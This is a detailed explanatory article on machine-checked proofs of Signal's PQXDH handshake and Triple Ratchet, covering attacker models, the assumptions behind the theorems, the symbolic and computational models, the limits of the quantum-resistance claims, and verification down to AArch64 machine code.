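In a description quoted by Schneier, DeepMind says its researchers worked with "a mix of models" to translate Signal's security goals into mathematics, and that human experts reviewed every specification. Antipov names two of the models as Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Gemini agents then wrote the proofs.

In Chaudhuri and colleagues' system, people guide the agent that writes specifications, while the agents that write proofs work on their own. A proof counts only if it proves the code meets the approved specification, so an agent that is stuck on a hard theorem can't replace it with an easier one.

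This arrangement relies heavily on the approval. Reviewing a specification is easier when reviewers can compare it with an official text. *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* explains that Microsoft starts from the published standard for each primitive in SymCrypt, its cryptographic library. Where the standard describes a loop or an update to a list of values, the Lean version follows it closely. Reviewers can similarly compare the specified protocol steps with Signal's documents. For the security goals, they have to judge whether a formula captures what the English promise was meant to guarantee.

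Experts make such mistakes too. Antipov reports that DeepMind's team found 15 gaps and errors in an earlier academic analysis of the Double Ratchet, though none was in Signal's working code.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that specification has become the bottleneck now that AI has made proofs easy to produce. They write for Runtime Verification, which sells this kind of work, so they have a commercial interest in the claim, but their example supports it. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had Opus 5.5 describe another Anthropic software package in Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but say a fully model-driven run doesn't yet establish that the code is correct, because a proof covers only its own model and specification. DeepMind's process goes further by having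 people approve each specification.

### What the attacker can do

The attacker in the paper controls the network and the servers and may steal long-term keys or one person's entire state, according to the anoni.net community's *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats* (2026).

An attacker who controls the network can intercept, change and send messages. The usual attacker in this kind of analysis has these powers, according to positive-intentions' *ProVerif Verification*, the documentation of a small messaging project. An attacker who also controls the servers can choose which prekeys Alice receives or pretend that Bob's one-time prekeys have run out. This attacker could be a hacker inside Signal's data centre or a dishonest employee. End-to-end encryption is supposed to work against both, so assuming a weaker attacker would have made the theorems much less useful.

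A thief who takes only Alice's long-term identity key can pose as her in new handshakes, but doesn't have the changing keys of her existing chats. A thief who takes her entire state, as Mallory did in the earlier example, also has those keys, including any stored for delayed messages.

The timing of a theft determines which messages the proven properties protect:

| When the attacker steals the keys | Is the message protected? |
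|---|---|
| After the phones have deleted that message's keys | Yes, by forward secrecy |
| While a phone still holds the message's key, or a key that leads to it | No |
| Before the phones mix in a new secret and then send the message | Yes, by post-compromise security, if the attacker doesn't interfere at the key update |

The condition in the last row is a serious restriction, because an attacker who controls the network and has just copied Alice's keys can insert their own public keys into the chat, as Mallory could. Post-compromise security therefore helps most against a thief who can't alter the traffic or doesn't do so in time. Somebody who copies a phone at a border checkpoint and then only records its traffic would be locked out of later messages, but might not be if they also run the phone's network.

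The attacker is also not allowed to break the primitives or use side channels. The anoni.net community adds that other secrets in memory are out of scope. All the theorems would still hold if an attacker got a key in one of these ways.

### What the theorems assume about users and their phones

Alice and Bob must each hold the other's true identity key from the start. This assumption considerably limits what an attacker can do by controlling the servers. The attacker can hand out false prekeys, but not a false identity key for Bob.

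The assumption can fail without any flaw in the encryption. In August 2022 intruders broke into Twilio, the company that sent Signal's verification codes by text message. Signal told its users that the intruders could have tried to register about 1,900 phone numbers on another device, and that one user had reported such a takeover. Registering a number on a new device normally creates a new identity key. Anyone who wrote to the stolen number for the first time would have received the intruder's key and encrypted their messages to the intruder. People who already had a chat with the victim would have seen an alert that the safety number had changed.

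The theorems about machine code, at least, also assume that each person uses only one device. This assumption fails for anyone who links a laptop to Signal. If Bob does so, Alice's phone encrypts each message separately for his phone and his laptop, and an attacker can try to change the list of his devices. Antipov mentions a method of linking an outsider's device to a protected chat without breaking any cryptography. Google's own threat researchers reported in February 2025 that groups aligned with Russia were doing this with malicious QR codes. Scanning one linked the attacker's device to the victim's account, and new messages then reached the victim and the attacker at the same time.

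Private keys must be random, and the theorems assume they are. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) cites a well-known failure announced in 2008 by the Debian project, which makes a widely used version of Linux. For almost two years, Debian had distributed the encryption library OpenSSL with a change that removed nearly all the randomness from its keys. Only 32,768 keys were possible for a given type of key and machine, so an attacker who tried a thousand a second could go through them all in 33 seconds. The keys looked normal and the programs that used them worked, which helps explain why the fault lasted so long.

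Finally, the primitives must be sound. This assumes both that the code computes what the standard prescribes and that the mathematical problem behind the standard is too hard for an attacker to solve. Microsoft's work on SymCrypt addresses the first assumption. Checking code against a standard doesn't help if the mathematical problem turns out to be easy. This happened in 2022 to SIKE, a KEM that had reached the fourth round of the US government's search for quantum-resistant methods. Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru recovered the key of its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core.

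### If Signal's lattice scheme were broken

Signal's own quantum-resistant KEM also depends on a mathematical problem staying hard. SPQR uses ML-KEM 768. PQXDH started in 2023 with Kyber, which NIST, the US standards agency, standardised with small changes as ML-KEM in August 2024.

In ML-KEM, the private key is roughly the solution to a large set of equations that are all slightly wrong. Suppose the secret is *x* = 3 and *y* = 1. Bob could publish 3*x* + 5*y* ≈ 13 and 7*x* + 2*y* ≈ 24, although the exact results are 14 and 23. An attacker can try every possibility when there are two unknowns, but ML-KEM 768 has 768 and keeps only remainders, as in the earlier Diffie-Hellman example. Nobody has published a practical way to solve its equations. Mathematicians can picture the problem as a search for a nearby point in a lattice, a regular grid in many dimensions. The numbers in ML-KEM's equations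 follow a repeating pattern, which keeps the keys small but gives an attacker extra structure to exploit.

Suppose that somebody used this structure to design an attack that breaks ML-KEM on a large quantum computer. DeepMind's result about the handshake has this form:

**If the primitives are sound, then the attacker can't learn the shared key.**

The sentence would still be true, because it only states what follows if the assumption holds. Lean's kernel would still accept the proof. The proof could not have revealed the problem, because it only describes how the KEM should behave and contains no argument that its equations are hard to solve. Even a verified implementation of ML-KEM would give no protection, since it would correctly carry out the broken method.

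The damage to Signal would depend on whether the attacker had a quantum computer. Without one, an attacker could not run the attack, and the Diffie-Hellman values would protect the handshake anyway. The theorems in the computational model would also still apply, because they cover only attackers with conventional computers, according to EconoTimes. But a large quantum computer would break Diffie-Hellman as well, so an attacker who had one and had recorded a handshake years earlier could recover all five pieces of the shared key. The symbolic proof of handshake secrecy against a future quantum attacker would still be valid, but it would no longer apply to Signal.

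A proof of this kind does help with the repair. It shows which guarantees depend on the KEM, and the reasoning about the protocol's steps should carry over to a sound replacement that behaves the same way. Somebody would have to adapt the proof to the new program, but would not have to redesign the protocol from scratch.

### How a valid proof can have the wrong goal

The assumptions so far can fail in the outside world while the specification is exactly what its authors intended. A specification can also contain a mistake of its own. Here is a reasonable first attempt at message authentication:

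**Whenever Bob's phone accepts a message as Alice's, Alice's phone sent that message to Bob.**

*It can be too weak.* If "that message" becomes "a message", the sentence still looks sensible, but once Alice has sent Bob a single "hello", an attacker can forge every later message without making the sentence false. Even the original wording has a gap. If Alice sends "Send Carol £50" once and an attacker gets Bob's phone to accept it twice, the sentence is still true, because Alice did send that message. To rule this out, the specification must require a separate sending for each acceptance.

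*It can be true for an empty reason.* A sentence of the form "whenever A happens, B is true" can't be false if A never happens. Suppose a mistake in the description of Bob's phone makes every decryption fail. His phone then never accepts a message, so any claim about what is true whenever it accepts one holds, however bad the encryption is. Contradictory assumptions have the same effect. If a specification assumes both that Alice's key never leaves her phone and that the attacker has a copy, no situation fits it, and any conclusion follows. Lean correctly accepts such a proof, because the logic is valid.

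One defence is to prove separately that an ordinary chat works, with Bob's phone accepting at least one message. Another is to check whether a program with a known flaw violates the specification. DeepMind's team did this with two old Signal bugs.

*A specification can be about the wrong thing.* In a specification, "Alice" usually means whoever holds a certain private key. If Bob's phone has stored Mallory's key under Alice's name, every message from Mallory satisfies the specification. "Accepts" may mean that the library has passed a message to the app, while Bob cares about the name the app then shows him. The username flaw in Signal's apps arose between those two steps.

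These mistakes can be tiny. In Verifpal, the teaching tool that Symbolic Software used to analyse Signal, a question mark after a check means that the phone stops if the check fails. Symbolic Software found that its own model of Signal lacked the mark on three decryption steps, which had concealed authentication failures. In a later experiment, Symbolic Software (2026) removed the mark from Alice's check of Bob's signature, so her phone still ran the check but continued even if it failed. One of six properties then failed: the first message was no longer secret if an attacker later obtained the identity keys.

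The company describes this bug as realistic because the program calls the right function with the right inputs but doesn't use the result. A specification that required only that Alice's phone check the signature would allow the bug. A reviewer has to notice that the specification should require the phone to stop when the signature is wrong.

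## What the two sets of theorems prove

A specification also has to define what counts as an attacker "learning" a secret. Cryptographers have two standard ways to define this, and Chaudhuri and colleagues used both. The symbolic model assumes the primitives are perfect, so an attacker either can work out a secret or can't. The computational model treats keys and messages as strings of bits, and a proof bounds the chance that an attacker with limited computing power succeeds.

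### An encrypted message in the symbolic model

Suppose Alice and Bob share a key *k*, and Alice sends Bob a secret *s* encrypted with it. In the symbolic model the encrypted message is just the expression enc(*k*, *s*), with no bytes behind it. Mallory, who records the traffic, can only extend what she knows by fixed rules:

- If she has a key and a message, she can encrypt the message with the key.
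- If she has enc(*k*, *s*) and also has *k*, she can get *s*.
- If she has *x*, she can compute KDF(*x*).

Mallory has enc(*k*, *s*). Only the second rule takes anything out of an encrypted message, and it requires *k*. Alice never sent *k*, and the other two rules only build longer expressions, so Mallory never gets *s*, however long she works.

Forward secrecy for a chain of keys follows in the same way. The KDF derives each chain key from the one before it. If Mallory steals the chain key *c*₃, she can use the third rule to derive *c*₄ and *c*₅. No rule lets her recover *c*₂, so she can't decrypt messages whose keys came from *c*₂ or earlier.

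A real protocol is harder because Mallory can take part in any number of chats and feed pieces of one into another, so nobody can list everything she might learn. The proof instead needs a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every rule and every step of the protocol, such as "*k* appears in Mallory's collection only inside messages encrypted with keys she doesn't have". A symbolic proof exposes a mistake in the protocol's logic by failing at the step that makes this statement false. That would happen if Alice's phone, in some rare case, sent *k* encrypted with an old key that Mallory had stolen.

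The drawback is that Mallory can do only what the rules allow. She can't guess, so in the model a four-digit PIN is as good a key as 32 random bytes. She also can't alter single bits of encrypted text unless the model's author added a rule for it. With some ciphers, flipping one bit of the encrypted text flips the same bit of the message. The characters "1" and "9" differ by one bit, so a real attacker could change "Pay Carol £10" to "Pay Carol £90" without knowing the key.

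### The same message in the computational model

In the computational model, *k* is 32 random bytes and Mallory can run any program within a limit on computing time. She might guess *s*, so secrecy can no longer mean that she never gets it. Cryptographers instead define secrecy with a game. Alice's phone tosses a coin and encrypts either "yes" or "no", padded to the same length. Mallory sees the encrypted message and guesses which word it contains. She would be right half the time without looking, so cryptographers measure how far her chance of winning exceeds one half and call this her advantage.

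Suppose first that all she can do is try keys, and that she recognises the right one when she finds it. If she tries *q* of the 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, she finds the right one with probability *q*/2²⁵⁶ and otherwise has to guess. Her chance of winning is:

**1/2 + q/2²⁵⁷**

A billion computers, each trying a billion keys a second, would get through about 3.2 × 10²⁷ keys in a century, which would give her an advantage of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵⁰. If the key were a four-digit PIN, she would try all 10,000 possibilities and win every time.

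Mallory may know a better method than trying keys, however, and nobody can list all possible methods. A computational proof gets round this by showing that any successful method would also break one of the primitives. Suppose Alice's phone computes the message key from a secret chain key with the KDF. The proof changes the game in two steps:

1. It replaces the message key with a truly random one. If this noticeably changed Mallory's chance of winning, her program could tell the KDF's output from random bytes, so the KDF would be weak.
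2. It encrypts meaningless filler in place of the "yes" or "no". If this noticeably changed her chance, her program could tell what the cipher had encrypted, so the cipher would be weak.

After the second step, the encrypted message has nothing to do with the coin, and Mallory's chance is exactly one half. Her advantage in the original game can't be larger than the two changes added together:

**Adv(Mallory) ≤ Adv(KDF) + Adv(cipher)**

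A whole protocol uses more primitives, and uses them many times. The standard form of the bound is then:

**Adv(protocol) ≤ n₁ · Adv(P₁) + n₂ · Adv(P₂) + … + δ**

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Adv(protocol) | The attacker's advantage against the protocol. For authentication, where the attacker has to forge a message instead of guessing a coin, it is simply the chance of success. |
| P₁, P₂, … | The primitives, such as the KDF, the cipher and the signature scheme. |
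| Adv(P₁), Adv(P₂), … | The chance of breaking each primitive with roughly the same computing time. |
| n₁, n₂, … | How often the proof relies on each primitive. These numbers usually grow with the number of chats and messages. |
| δ | The chance of an unlucky accident, such as two phones picking the same random key. For *m* random 32-byte values it is at most m²/2²⁵⁷. |

Suppose a protocol uses four primitives, an attacker can break each with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and the proof relies on each about a million times (2²⁰). If we ignore δ, which is far smaller, the attacker's advantage is at most 2⁻⁷⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻²⁴.

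The multipliers can matter a great deal. Some proofs depend on guessing in advance which two messages the attacker will target, which makes the multiplier the square of the number of messages. With a trillion messages (about 2⁴⁰), the same calculation gives 2⁻¹⁸, or one in 262,144. The theorem then offers little reassurance, though this doesn't mean an attack exists.

The right-hand side also contains the assumption that the primitives are sound. Nobody has proved that Adv(P) is small for the key exchanges or ciphers that Signal uses. Cryptographers believe it because years of attempts to break them have failed.

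### What DeepMind's theorems cover

VPNLab's editors count ten theorems in DeepMind's work. EconoTimes and the anoni.net community describe the theorems by the properties they prove. Proving one property can take several theorems, so the rows below don't correspond one-to-one with the ten theorems.

| Property | Part of the protocol | Model | Attacker's computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handshake secrecy | PQXDH | Symbolic | Quantum, after the handshake |
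| Message secrecy | PQXDH with the Triple Ratchet | Computational | Conventional |
| Message authentication | PQXDH with the Triple Ratchet | Computational | Conventional |
| Forward secrecy | PQXDH with the Triple Ratchet | Computational | Conventional |
| Post-compromise security | PQXDH with the Triple Ratchet | Computational | Conventional, with no interference at the next key update |

The anoni.net community also lists handshake authentication among the proven properties but doesn't say in which model it was proven. EconoTimes reports that the two old Signal bugs the team used as a test each violated a symbolic theorem.

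### How much of the quantum resistance is proved

Of the four properties, only handshake secrecy has a proof against a quantum attacker. Antipov likewise writes that the work doesn't fully confirm post-quantum security. The paper's abstract could give the impression that all four properties hold against quantum computers, because it lists them after referring to "Signal's post-quantum PQXDH handshake and Triple Ratchet". In that phrase, "post-quantum" describes the design of the two parts.

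A symbolic model can represent a quantum computer by adding a rule that lets the attacker get the private key from a Diffie-Hellman public key. With this rule, Mallory can compute all four Diffie-Hellman results from a recorded handshake, but not SS, the secret that Alice's phone wrapped for Bob's quantum-resistant prekey. The proof must also show that she can't get SS any other way, such as from a phone that sends it unprotected in some unusual case.

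Mallory gains this power only after the handshake. If she had it earlier, she could forge Bob's signature on a prekey of her own, and Alice's phone would wrap SS for her.

The symbolic theorem therefore supports the claim that PQXDH puts its quantum-resistant ingredient in the right place and doesn't reveal it, but it doesn't give the probability that an attack succeeds. The computational theorems put upper bounds on that probability, but only for conventional attackers. If a bound includes a term for Diffie-Hellman, a large quantum computer raises that term to nearly 1, which makes the bound too high to be informative.

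A computational proof against quantum attackers would have to rely on the KEM, not Diffie-Hellman. It would also have to work when the attacker's program runs on a quantum computer, and some standard arguments fail in that case. For example, some proofs run the attacker's program partway, save its state, and then run it again from that state with a different input. Nobody can do this with an arbitrary quantum program, because quantum states can't in general be copied and measuring them disturbs them.

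The result for SPQR is even more limited. According to the anoni.net community, the proof shows that the Triple Ratchet is no weaker than the Double Ratchet, but not that SPQR provides the extra recovery against quantum attackers that Signal added it for.

The phone computes each message key from a Double Ratchet key and an SPQR key. To show that the combination is no weaker than the Double Ratchet alone, it's enough to prove that the message key is secret whenever the Double Ratchet key is, even if the attacker knows the SPQR key. That would be true even if SPQR were useless and always supplied 32 zero bytes. SPQR helps when the attacker knows the Double Ratchet key but not the SPQR key. Proving that benefit requires showing that SPQR brings in fresh secrets after a theft and that the attacker can't learn them.

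Knowing that SPQR does no harm is still useful. SPQR added a lot of new code to the computation of every message key, and a mistake in how the phone combined the two keys could have weakened chats that were secure before.

But DeepMind's theorems don't cover the attack SPQR was built to stop, in which someone steals keys today, records the later traffic and waits for a quantum computer to decrypt it.

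*Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* (Bhargavan, 2025) describes how the verification company Cryspen contributed to a separate formal analysis of SPQR's design and implementation. Cryspen had earlier helped Signal analyse and improve PQXDH, and the two worked together on SPQR from the start of its design. Their analysis is a better place than DeepMind's proof to look for evidence that SPQR resists quantum computers.

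Three kinds of quantum attack on a chat therefore have quite different standing:

| What the attacker does | What DeepMind proved |
|---|---|
| Records a handshake and breaks its Diffie-Hellman values years later | The shared key stays secret, in the symbolic model only |
| Copies the keys on a phone, records later traffic and then gets a quantum computer | Nothing about recovery through SPQR |
| Has a quantum computer during the handshake | Nothing, and PQXDH isn't designed to authenticate people against this attacker |

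Most people's chats belong in the first row, since nobody has copied their keys. The quantum theorem that EconoTimes and the anoni.net community report is about the handshake itself. Both ratchets start from the handshake's shared key, so there is a good informal argument that keeping the handshake secret also protects the messages that follow.

### Recovery and the next key update

The post-compromise theorem assumes that the attacker does not interfere during the next key update. No proof could remove this condition for the Double Ratchet. An attacker who has copied everything on Alice's phone can compute whatever the phone can, so Bob's phone cannot distinguish the attacker's messages from hers.

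The earlier seven-message example shows how long the danger lasts. If Mallory replaces the new public key in Bob's reply, message 5, with her own, Alice's phone carries out its next exchange with Mallory, who can then read message 6. If Mallory leaves message 5 alone, she still has one chance to deceive Bob by stopping message 6 and sending him a forged one containing her own public key.

Once the real message 6 has reached Bob, Mallory can no longer swap keys in that chat. Both phones have mixed in a secret that Mallory doesn't know, and any new chain starts from that secret. So if the two people answer each other quickly, the condition covers only a short period.

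### Why use both models?

Each model makes up for a weakness of the other. The symbolic model is simpler, so it is easier to follow a protocol through unusual cases, such as lost messages and repeated handshakes. It also let the team include a quantum attacker without dealing with quantum programs. But its results depend on having the right list of rules. The computational model needs no such list, because the attacker may run any program. The change from £10 to £90 would count as a forgery even if nobody had thought of that trick. Signal prevents it by attaching an authentication tag to each message.

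A symbolic theorem about PQXDH doesn't automatically give a computational one. Martín Abadi and Phillip Rogaway showed in 2000 that symbolic proofs do carry over for a simple language of encrypted messages, as long as no key encrypts itself, directly or through a cycle of other keys. Later researchers extended the idea to richer protocols, but only under conditions on the primitives. Diffie-Hellman is a difficult case because its keys have algebraic relations that simple symbolic rules leave out.

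Some attacks fall outside both models as people normally use them:

- *Blocking messages.* An attacker who controls the network can stop every message from arriving. Secrecy and authentication still hold, because Bob's phone never accepts anything.
- *Watching the traffic.* The game with "yes" and "no" pads both answers to the same length, because encryption doesn't hide how long a message is. It also doesn't hide when Alice's phone sent it.
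- *Showing messages to others.* Bob can pass on what Alice wrote. Signal's designers also wanted to make it hard for him to prove to a third party that she wrote it, a property called deniability, which isn't among the four that DeepMind proved.

Using two models doesn't relax the assumptions about random keys, sound primitives and side channels either, because both sets of theorems start from them.

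### The 15 gaps in an earlier analysis

Computational proofs are long, and until recently nearly all of them existed only on paper, where a referee can miss a faulty step. DeepMind's team found 15 gaps and errors in an earlier analysis of the Double Ratchet, but Antipov doesn't name that analysis or say what method it used. It could be any of several, because researchers have been publishing proofs about Signal's ratchet since Cohn-Gordon and colleagues' 2016 study.

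The two-step proof above shows how such a mistake can arise. Its first step replaces the message key with a random one, on the grounds that Mallory doesn't know the chain key. But if the definition of forward secrecy lets her copy the phone at any moment, she can copy it while it still holds the chain key, and those grounds are false. Requiring that the phone has already deleted the key repairs the proof. A smaller mistake would be to leave δ, the chance of an unlucky accident, out of the final bound. Lean is good at exposing both kinds of mistake because it doesn't accept "clearly" or "the other case is similar" as a step.

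Neither mistake changes anything on Alice's phone, and neither does correcting it, because the proof is about a mathematical description of the ratchet. An error in the proof removes a reason to believe that the design is secure, but it doesn't by itself give anyone a way to read messages.

Sometimes, though, a faulty proof hides a real weakness. OCB2, an encryption method with a security proof published in 2004, became an international standard. In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu found a gap in the proof and used it to forge messages. So it's reasonable to ask whether any of the 15 mistakes concealed a flaw in Signal.

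The available evidence suggests that the design did not fail in the same places. The team found no new vulnerabilities in the parts it examined, according to the WIRED article that Schneier excerpts. It also proved its own theorems about the ratchet, which would be hard to do if the design had those flaws.

The number 15 is less informative than it looks, because a forgotten δ and a false central claim would each count as one mistake. Antipov doesn't report how serious the 15 mistakes were or how many the authors could fix without weakening their result.

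## Carrying the proof down to machine instructions

Theorems about a model of the protocol protect Alice only if the instructions on her phone follow that model. Errors can enter when somebody writes the design as source code, or when a compiler translates that code into instructions.

Apple fixed a mistake of the first kind in February 2014. When an iPhone or Mac connected to a secure website, it was supposed to check a signature on the key the website sent. The source code contained the line "goto fail" twice in a row. The first copy jumped to the end of the function if an earlier check had failed. The second had no condition, so the program always jumped, skipped the signature check and reported success. An attacker on the same network could pose as the website, even though the protocol's design was sound. If libsignal's check of Bob's prekeys contained the same mistake, every proof about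 the design of PQXDH would still be valid.

The second step went wrong for Kyber, the KEM that PQXDH started with. Its reference code avoided branches that depend on secret bits, because a branch can take longer one way than the other. In 2024 Antoon Purnal of the security company PQShield showed that Clang, a widely used compiler, added such a branch under certain settings. The program's results were still correct, but an attacker who timed it could recover the private key for the smallest version of Kyber in under ten minutes.

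Compilers sometimes produce wrong results too. Rust's developers have switched off one optimisation more than once because LLVM, the part of the compiler that generates machine instructions, turned correct programs into faulty ones.

A proof about the final machine instructions can expose errors from either step, but DeepMind's theorems would not have revealed the leak in Kyber because they don't cover side channels.

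### A mathematical description of the processor

To reason about instructions, Lean needs machine-code semantics, a mathematical description of what each instruction does. AlphaProof Code includes one for AArch64. Mazzucato, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code*, explain how such a description works for Amazon's cryptographic routines. At any moment, the processor is in a state made up of:

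- *registers*, which each hold a 64-bit number and have names such as x0 and x1
- *the program counter*, which holds the address of the next instruction
- *flags*, single bits that record facts about a recent result, such as whether two numbers were equal
- *memory*, with one byte at each address, which contains the program itself as well as its data

Each instruction is a function from one state to the next. For example, "add 1 to x0" increases x0 by one and the program counter by four (because each instruction is four bytes long), and leaves everything else the same.

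Mazzucato and colleagues give a small loop as an example. The addresses here are an illustration:

| Address | Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | `mov x0, xzr` | Sets x0 to 0 |
| 1004 | `add x0, x0, #1` | Adds 1 to x0 |
| 1008 | `cmp x0, #3` | Sets the zero flag to 1 if x0 equals 3, and otherwise to 0 |
| 1012 | `bne 1004` | Goes back to 1004 if the zero flag is 0, and otherwise carries on |

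Suppose x0 contains 77, left over from an earlier calculation. The four instructions then take ten steps:

| Step | Instruction | x0 | Zero flag | Program counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 77 | 0 | 1000 |
| 1 | `mov` | 0 | 0 | 1004 |
| 2 | `add` | 1 | 0 | 1008 |
| 3 | `cmp` | 1 | 0 | 1012 |
| 4 | `bne` | 1 | 0 | 1004 |
| 5 | `add` | 2 | 0 | 1008 |
| 6 | `cmp` | 2 | 0 | 1012 |
| 7 | `bne` | 2 | 0 | 1004 |
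| 8 | `add` | 3 | 0 | 1008 |
| 9 | `cmp` | 3 | 1 | 1012 |
| 10 | `bne` | 3 | 1 | 1016 |

The statement to prove about this program has three parts:

- **Precondition:** memory contains these four instructions from address 1000 onwards, and the program counter is 1000.
- **Postcondition:** the processor eventually reaches address 1016 with x0 equal to 3.
- **Frame condition:** by then, nothing has changed except x0, the flags and the program counter.

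The precondition doesn't restrict x0, so the statement covers all 2⁶⁴ starting values, while the table covers only one. For a loop that counted to a billion, the table would also need three billion rows. A proof instead uses the fact that x0 is below the target every time the processor arrives at address 1004. Each pass adds 1, so x0 either reaches the target, which ends the loop, or is still below it. Because x0 rises on every pass, the loop must end.

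Without the frame condition, a routine could compute the right answer, overwrite Alice's chain key on the way and still satisfy the statement. The frame condition also makes it possible to combine proofs, without which verifying large programs would be unmanageable. If a routine can't change the part of memory that contains the key, a proof about the larger program can treat the key as unchanged without going through the routine's instructions again.

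The processor eventually reaches the comparison at 1008 with x0 equal to 2, after step 5, and eventually reaches it with x0 equal to 3, after step 8. Both claims are true, but combining them would wrongly imply that x0 holds both values at once. Mazzucato and colleagues avoid such false conclusions by including the number of steps in the statement.

"Eventually" can also mean after a very long time. Without its first instruction, the loop would still end with x0 equal to 3, whatever x0 contained at the start. But if x0 started at 3, it would have to run through all 2⁶⁴ values before returning to 3, which would take nearly 600 years at a billion passes a second.

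### From instructions to the protocol

The loop's postcondition describes a number in a register, but DeepMind's theorems are about secrets and forged messages, so Chaudhuri and colleagues had to link the program's behaviour to a model of the protocol.

Such a link generally starts with a dictionary between the program's memory and the protocol model. Its entries might be "these 32 bytes are Alice's current chain key" or "this byte is 1 once the handshake is complete". The proof then follows the instructions from one point where the program sends or receives something to the next, and has to show that the model allows a matching step each time. If it always does, every run of the program corresponds to a run of the model, so an attack on the program would also be an attack on the model. A security theorem about the model then applies to the program.

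In the model, Alice's phone continues if the signature on Bob's prekey is valid and stops if it isn't. In the compiled program, one function might check the signature and leave 1 or 0 in x0, and a comparison and a branch would then determine what happens next. The proof has to cover both values. If the branch were missing, as it effectively was in Apple's code, the program would send a message when the model only allows it to stop, and the proof would fail at that instruction.

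The computational theorems require more, because they are about probabilities. The program has to pick its keys with the same probabilities as in the model, which is why the assumption about random keys is needed.

The proof replaces each primitive with a description of what it should do, such as "the result is 1 exactly when the signature is valid", rather than following the processor through the arithmetic inside the signature check. At machine level, the description also has to include a frame condition, which states what memory the routine leaves unchanged, because a real routine could return the right answer but write one byte too far, into a neighbouring key. The theorems would then be true of a program that differs from the real one. Rust prevents most errors of this kind, except in code that programmers mark as "unsafe", which they often use in primitives to gain speed.

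Somebody else's proof could fill this gap, but only if it covers the code libsignal uses. Amazon, for example, has verified machine code for Signal's usual elliptic curve, but libsignal uses a different implementation of the curve. A proof about the primitives' Rust source would also help, though anyone relying on it would have to trust the compiler for that part.

Nasrabadi's (2025) doctoral thesis at Saarland University connects machine code with a protocol in another way. Its framework, CryptoBap, takes programs for ARMv8 (the processor generation that introduced AArch64) or RISC-V (an open instruction set), extracts a model of the protocol from the instructions, and passes it to existing protocol-analysis tools. Nobody has to write the model by hand, but the result depends on the extraction and on those tools. In DeepMind's project, the link between machine code and protocol is part of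 the proof that Lean's kernel checks.

### Verifying the design, the source code or the machine code

PQShield's *Formally verifying AVX2 rejection sampling for ML-KEM* explains that people can verify cryptography at many levels, from the design of a protocol to machine code, and that each level suits different properties and tools. Microsoft, Apple and Amazon have all verified parts of their own cryptographic libraries, and they chose different levels:

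| Level | Examples | Main gain | Main cost | What remains to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Cohn-Gordon and colleagues' analysis of Signal | One proof serves every program that follows the design | The proof misses all mistakes in the code | The source code and the compiler |
| Source code | Microsoft's SymCrypt, Apple's corecrypto | Easier proofs, which don't depend on one compiled version | The tools may not handle all of the code | The compiler and the verification tools' model of the source code |
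| Machine code | Amazon's s2n-bignum, DeepMind's test program | No need to trust the compiler | Longer proofs, and separate ones for each kind of processor | The machine-code semantics |

Microsoft verifies Rust code as its engineers write it. A tool called Aeneas translates the code into functions in Lean, and Rust's rules make this much easier. While one part of a Rust program is allowed to change a value, no other part can use it. Aeneas can therefore turn "change this array" into "take an array and return a new one", and nobody has to prove that the change doesn't affect other data. Machine code has no such rules, and two arrays are just two ranges of addresses, so the proof has to show that they don't overlap.

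Microsoft gives the example of a function in ML-KEM that transforms a list of 256 numbers. The theorem shows that, for every valid input, the function returns what the official standard prescribes. The Lean version also represents the possibility that the Rust code stops with an error, so the theorem rules that out too. Microsoft's first release has complete proofs for its Rust versions of ML-KEM and SHA-3, a family of hash functions. Test builds of Windows already use these Rust versions.

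SymCrypt uses special fast instructions on processors that have them, so the tools translate the code once for each kind of processor and merge the results. People write short descriptions of some of these instructions in Lean and review them by hand, so even this source-level proof relies on a little machine-code semantics. When engineers change the Rust code, they can regenerate the Lean version and rerun the proofs. If a proof fails, either it needs updating or the new code is wrong. Signal Shot, a separate project to verify Signal in Lean, also plans to use Aeneas.

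Apple published proofs in May 2026 for corecrypto, the cryptographic library on every iPhone and Mac. Luca Reinhardt reported for the site devtake that they cover ML-KEM and ML-DSA, a quantum-resistant signature scheme, and that Apple puts the number of active devices at 2.5 billion. The proofs largely assume that the compiler is correct. This is reasonable because the same compiler builds a lot of other software, where many of its errors would show up. But Purnal's discovery is a warning that errors can go unnoticed for years when they don't affect a program's results.

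The proofs for **Amazon's** s2n-bignum library don't depend on a compiler, because programmers wrote its arithmetic routines directly as processor instructions, for both ARM and x86, the instruction set of most PCs. Mazzucato and colleagues count 615 routines and 1,013 proven properties. The proofs come to 860,000 lines in HOL Light, another proof assistant, or about 1,400 lines per routine.

The fastest routines are hard to verify directly, so for some of them Mazzucato and colleagues proved that the fast version gives the same results as a slower, simpler one that is easier to prove correct.

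They also proved that some routines take the same amount of time regardless of the secret data. Suppose a program compares a 16-byte secret with an attacker's guess and stops at the first wrong byte. The attacker can find the secret one byte at a time by timing the comparison. This takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, instead of up to 2¹²⁸. A safe version always compares all 16 bytes. This proof is best done on machine code because a compiler could turn the safe version into the unsafe one.

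Machine-level proof requires people to repeat much of the work for each kind of processor. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported proofs of security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, but the code was compiled for RISC-V, and most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM. DeepMind's proof has an advantage here because it uses the instruction set of most phones.

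AI may make this repetition practical. Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental cryptographic library, supports six instruction sets. Language models wrote its machine-level code, the proofs and the first drafts of the specifications, which people then reviewed. The developers let the models try complicated ways to make the code faster, because a version that gave wrong results would fail its proof. But each instruction set needs its own semantics, and people have to review the semantics for all six.

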